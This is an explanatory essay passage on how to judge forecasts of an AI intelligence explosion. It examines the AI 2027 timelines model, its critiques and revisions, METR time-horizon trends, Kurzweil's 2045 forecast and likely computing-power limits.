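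In the 1930s the philosopher Karl Popper argued that a theory is scientific only if some observation could show it to be false. "There will be an intelligence explosion one day" fails this test because no number of years without one would refute it. "There will never be an intelligence explosion" passes because a single explosion would refute it, but that doesn't make it any more likely to be true.

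A prediction can also pass Popper's test without any support. Someone who draws a date for the singularity out of a hat has made a falsifiable prediction. Von Foerster and colleagues named the day on which world population would become infinite, which made their forecast very easy to refute.

Forecasts that give probabilities are harder to refute. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 30 per cent chance by the end of 2027, and another gives it 5 per cent. If the event happens, that is fairly strong evidence in favour of the first forecaster, whose probability was six times as high. If it doesn't happen, we learn little about which of them to trust, because the first gave that outcome a 70 per cent chance and the second gave it 95 per cent, a ratio of only about 1.4.

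Conditions attached to a forecast can also prevent a clear test. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which accompanied *AI 2027*, assumed no large catastrophe, deliberate slowdown or serious supply chain disruption. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project made its forecasts conditional on AI progress going as fast as is technically feasible. This separates engineering questions from political ones, but if companies pause their work for safety reasons and the predicted AI arrives late, the delay no longer counts clearly against the forecast.

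### Questions to ask of any forecast

It helps to ask first whether anyone measures the quantity in the forecast. Many singularity forecasts start with a measured quantity and end with an unmeasured one, so the step between them needs its own evidence. Kurzweil had data on computing per dollar but made predictions about intelligence. Lifland and Jurkovic started with METR's time horizon and forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder". Each copy of this AI would complete coding tasks 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer, and the company could run 30 times as many copies as it has research engineers with 5 per cent of its computing power. Lifland's median estimate of the time horizon such an AI would need was ten years, and Jurkovic's was six weeks.

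The distance between the data and the forecast also matters, because errors in technology forecasts grow with time. Counting years can understate that distance if the quantity grows quickly. In METR's data, the 80 per cent time horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-3 to 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about nine doublings. Jurkovic's requirement was another ten doublings away and Lifland's another 16, so both forecasts covered more growth than there had been since GPT-3.

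A close fit is more convincing if the forecaster chose the curve before seeing how well it fitted. Someone who tries twenty formulas and keeps the best one will usually match the past well, even if the formula has nothing to do with the cause. Forecasters can guard against this by testing the curve on data they held back when fitting it. They should also compare it with equally simple alternatives, because exponential and hyperbolic curves can both fit the same data better than a straight line.

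A stated error range is useful only if we know which sources of error it includes. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted a logistic curve to AI scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and projected that AI would reach the level of the best human in 2026. They explained that the range around this date reflected only uncertainty about the highest possible score. Lifland's own 80 per cent range, which allowed for other sources of error, ran from September 2025 to January 2031. Forecasters can easily leave out uncertainty about the choice of formula, which is often the largest source of error over long periods.

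We also need to know what has been producing the trend and whether it can continue. As Thorstad argues, rapid growth today is not enough for a singularity unless it lasts. We can check this by listing what the trend has used up, such as money, electricity, researchers or easy ideas, and asking how much of each is left.

A forecaster should say in advance what observation would count against the forecast, and by what date. This limits later reinterpretation, but whoever grades the forecast still has some choices to make. When the AI Futures Project compared *AI 2027* with events in August 2026, it put real progress at 70 to 90 per cent of the predicted speed, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. The forecast's biggest error was about how important the public would consider AI, and the project wondered whether it had chosen the wrong survey to measure this.

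### Three curves that start alike

A simple example shows why the choice of curve matters. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year. Compare it with a logistic curve that has the same start and a ceiling of 1,000, and with a hyperbolic curve that has an exponent r of 1.1 and the same initial growth rate. After t years, the three curves are:

- exponential: 2^t
- logistic: 1,000 / (1 + 999 × 2^(−t))
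- hyperbolic: (1 − t/14.4)^(−10)

| Year | Logistic | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 4 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 7.9 | 8 | 10.3 |
| 5 | 31 | 32 | 70 |
| 10 | 506 | 1,024 | 135,000 |
| 15 | 970 | 32,768 | no finite value |

The logistic curve is 3 per cent below the exponential in year 5 and half as high by year 10. As Ord explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the effect that eventually stops exponential growth may be present from the beginning but too small to notice. Here the logistic curve's ceiling lowers its initial growth rate by 0.1 per cent. The hyperbolic curve reaches a finite-time singularity in year 14.4.

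Now suppose each measurement is typically wrong by 20 per cent. The exponential stays less than 20 per cent above the logistic curve until the second half of the eighth year, when the logistic curve has reached a sixth of its ceiling. Before then, a forecaster would have little chance of noticing the ceiling.

The hyperbolic curve is more than twice as high as the exponential by year 5, but this gap only helps forecasters who already know the initial growth rate. In practice, they have to estimate it from the same noisy data. An exponential that starts at 0.89 and multiplies by 2.34 each year stays within 12 per cent of the hyperbolic curve at every yearly measurement from year 0 to year 5, so nobody could reliably tell the two apart with errors of 20 per cent. Yet by year 10 the fitted exponential reaches about 4,300, while the hyperbolic curve reaches 135,000.

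More measurements would help if their errors were independent, but much less if the errors had a common cause, such as a set of tests that was too easy for every AI.

### The curve behind AI 2027

Lifland and Jurkovic faced this problem with METR's data. METR had found that the time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, but every three and a half months from 2024 onward. Lifland and Jurkovic settled on a current doubling time of 4.5 months and divided their probability among three possible futures. The table shows how many months the time horizon would take to grow from 15 minutes to the length each forecaster requires.

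| Each doubling takes | Weight (Lifland / Jurkovic) | Months to reach six weeks | Months to reach ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 45% / 40% | 29 | 37 |
| The same time | 45% / 50% | 45 | 73 |
| 10% more time than the last | 10% / 10% | 72 | 168 |

These figures leave out AI's own contribution to research. The model added that contribution to all three curves, so even the curve labeled exponential accelerated over time.

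In the super-exponential case, infinitely many doublings fit into 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, so the time horizon would become infinite around the end of 2028 even if AI contributed nothing to research. With a constant doubling time, it would be only about six weeks by then.

Lifland and Jurkovic gave two main reasons for the super-exponential curve. One was the faster growth since 2024, though they noted this was based on few data points. The other was that, for people, going from one-month to two-month tasks seems easier than going from one-day to two-day tasks. They weren't sure this would hold for AI, which had relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning. They did not explain why each doubling should take 10 per cent less time rather than 5 or 20 per cent.

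In a June 2025 critique, a physicist who blogs as titotal objected that the model was too complicated for so few data points and that many other curves fitted the data equally well. The model's date for the singularity also did not depend on how capable AI was at the start. If the time horizon had been 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the curve would still have reached infinity after 45 months.

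Titotal also ran the model backwards and found that it fitted earlier time horizons poorly and implied that AI had once slowed AI research. A graph that the forecasters had shared to illustrate *AI 2027* did not come from the model.

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, published in December 2025, rejected most of the criticism but accepted several errors. A bug had caused the strange result about AI's past effect on research. The published model had AI making research 3.06 times as fast at the halfway point to the superhuman coder, but Lifland had intended 1.87 times. Fixing this made the median date nine months later. The corrected model also matched past time horizons much better, but the group called this lucky because it had not made the comparison before publication.

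The AI Futures Project replied to the 15-nanosecond objection that anyone who lowers the starting time horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because doublings become easier as AI becomes more capable. Under this rule, starting at 15 nanoseconds would delay the singularity by about 160 years. This answers the objection, but it also shows how much the forecast depends on assuming that each doubling is easier than the last.

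The group paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. The fixes they suggested, together with some smaller improvements, moved the median forecast for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 in the version with Lifland's estimates. The chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to about 30 per cent. The group also added a warning that the forecast relied heavily on intuitive judgement. It still defended publishing the model, arguing that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone".

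The forecasters kept the super-exponential curve and said they should have given it a probability of more than 45 per cent. Their main argument is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. If such an AI is possible with finite computing power and research, the time horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

This is a good argument for a steep rise eventually, but it doesn't show when the rise begins. To check the curve's shape, Lifland estimated how much easier the later doublings would be, without looking at what his answers implied for the model. When he compared tasks lasting hours with tasks lasting weeks, his estimates implied that each doubling is about 7 per cent easier than the last. When he compared weeks with years, the figure was about 30 per cent. This suggests the model's curve rises too steeply at first and not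 steeply enough later. The forecasters tried other functions, found none that was both better and similarly simple, and kept the original.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that the length of tasks AIs can complete is already growing super-exponentially for software work with easily checked results. An AI that keeps noticing and correcting its mistakes can keep working almost indefinitely, so each doubling of task length is easier than the last. METR's current tasks are too short to test this well.

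AI Futures Project had meanwhile replaced the model with its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one, largely because it projected a smaller AI speedup of research before that point. In August 2026 the group said that forecasts based on the time horizon had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knew what time horizon full automation would require, and disagreements about the curve led to vastly different dates.

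The group now gives most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. The simplest version of this method assumes that the uplift's excess over 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift was 2, that the excess doubled every five months, and that full automation of coding would require an uplift of 20. The excess would then take 21 months to grow from 1 to 19, which gives a date in mid-2028. If the uplift was only 1.04, which Kokotajlo considered roughly the lowest plausible value, it would take 45 months. The new method depends less on the shape of the curve, but its starting value is hard to measure.

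The group found it encouraging that separate forecasts based on time horizons, uplift and company revenue gave similar dates. Their agreement is weaker support than three independent studies would provide, because the same people chose the inputs for all three forecasts. The group acknowledged that it might have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views.

### Four forecasts compared

The next table applies the questions to *AI 2027*'s original time-horizon curve and to three other forecasts.

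| Question | METR's trend, one year ahead | Kurzweil's 2045 | *AI 2027*'s curve | Self-sustaining acceleration is near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the quantity measured? | Yes, up to about 16 hours | Computing per dollar is, intelligence is not | The time horizon is, the required level is a guess | Partly, but a key input comes from staff estimates |
| How far does it reach? | About two to four doublings | 40 years from 2005 | 10 to 16 doublings | From a 9% to a 15% gain per index point |
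| How was the curve chosen? | As a simple exponential, with disputed steepness | As an exponential, with S-curves as rivals | Mostly by argument, with little testing | No curve, but a threshold from a model |
| Is the error stated? | For each AI, but not for the choice of trend | No | Yes, 2025 to 2039 (Lifland's 80% range) | Not as a range |
| Will the mechanism persist? | Probably for a year, if investment continues | Only if new hardware replaces old repeatedly | Only if longer tasks keep getting easier to learn | Only if AI takes over more research |
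| What would count against it? | A time horizon well below the trend in a year, on longer tests | No human-level AI by the end of 2029 | Missed milestones on the stated dates | A gain that stays below 15%, though nobody has set a date |

METR's trend gives the clearest short-range extrapolation, but even a one-year forecast depends on the doubling time assumed. If an AI has a time horizon of 12 hours, a doubling time of seven months gives 39 hours a year later, and a doubling time of four months gives 96. Both figures are above the range that METR can measure reliably, so checking them will require longer tasks.

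Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity in 2045 begins with a well-measured trend, but there are no data for the step from cheap computing to a transformed civilisation. If there is no human-level AI at the end of 2029, that would refute an earlier step in his forecast, but not necessarily the date of the singularity. *AI 2027* was much better at stating its errors and naming milestones, though its curve had little support.

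The forecast of self-sustaining acceleration is based on comparing an estimate with a threshold, not on extending a curve. The estimate looks close to the threshold, but both numbers are uncertain. Better data from AI companies could improve them within months, whereas no new data could improve a forecast about 2045 as much.

### What the questions cannot settle

A forecast can do well on most of these questions and still fail because the trend runs out of something it needs, such as computing power. Cunningham and colleagues warn that limits on electricity, capital or the wider economy may slow the growth of computing power, and they note that better algorithms have historically depended on that growth too. METR researchers have written a paper on how slower growth in the computing power used for training could slow AI progress. The AI Futures Project assumes in its model that growth in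 computing power and the human research workforce will slow over time.

Some slowdown is unavoidable if training costs keep rising faster than the economy. If the largest training run costs $1 billion and the cost triples every year, a single run would cost more than the world now produces in a year within eleven years.

We can roughly estimate how a slowdown would affect the Epoch Capabilities Index. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that a tenfold increase in computing power adds about 15 points and that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. If training computing power grew fourfold a year, the index would rise about 16 points annually. If that growth fell to 1.5-fold, the index would rise about 10. If algorithmic progress also slowed to a doubling each year, because researchers had less computing power for experiments, it would rise about 7. AI would still improve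 quickly, but extrapolating the earlier rate for five years would overestimate the index by about 45 points.

Forecasts of a slowdown should meet the same standard as forecasts of an explosion. The limits are real and growth must slow eventually, but we can't tell from that when it will. Companies may raise more money if AI becomes more profitable. In August 2026, Brendan Halstead, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, wrote that he expected more investment than he had in December 2025, when the group last updated the model's data on computing power and other inputs. A useful forecast of a slowdown would state how much computing power companies will have in a particular year.

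A speculation can also be reasonable and turn out to be true. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction, although he knew of no element that could sustain one. In 1945 the United States destroyed two cities with nuclear weapons. Nobody could have predicted these weapons by extending the trend in chemical explosives. But we remember Szilard partly because he was right, and many other ideas with a plausible mechanism came to nothing. His example shows only that the lack of a trend is not enough to dismiss a new mechanism.

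Self-improving AI may be such a mechanism. Data from the decades when people did all the research can't show what happens when AI does it. Once AI takes over, a self-sustaining acceleration could be hard to see at first. With the exponent of 1.1 in the earlier example, the percentage growth rate doubles only after the quantity has grown 1,024-fold. This takes a little over seven years, which is half of the period before the singularity.
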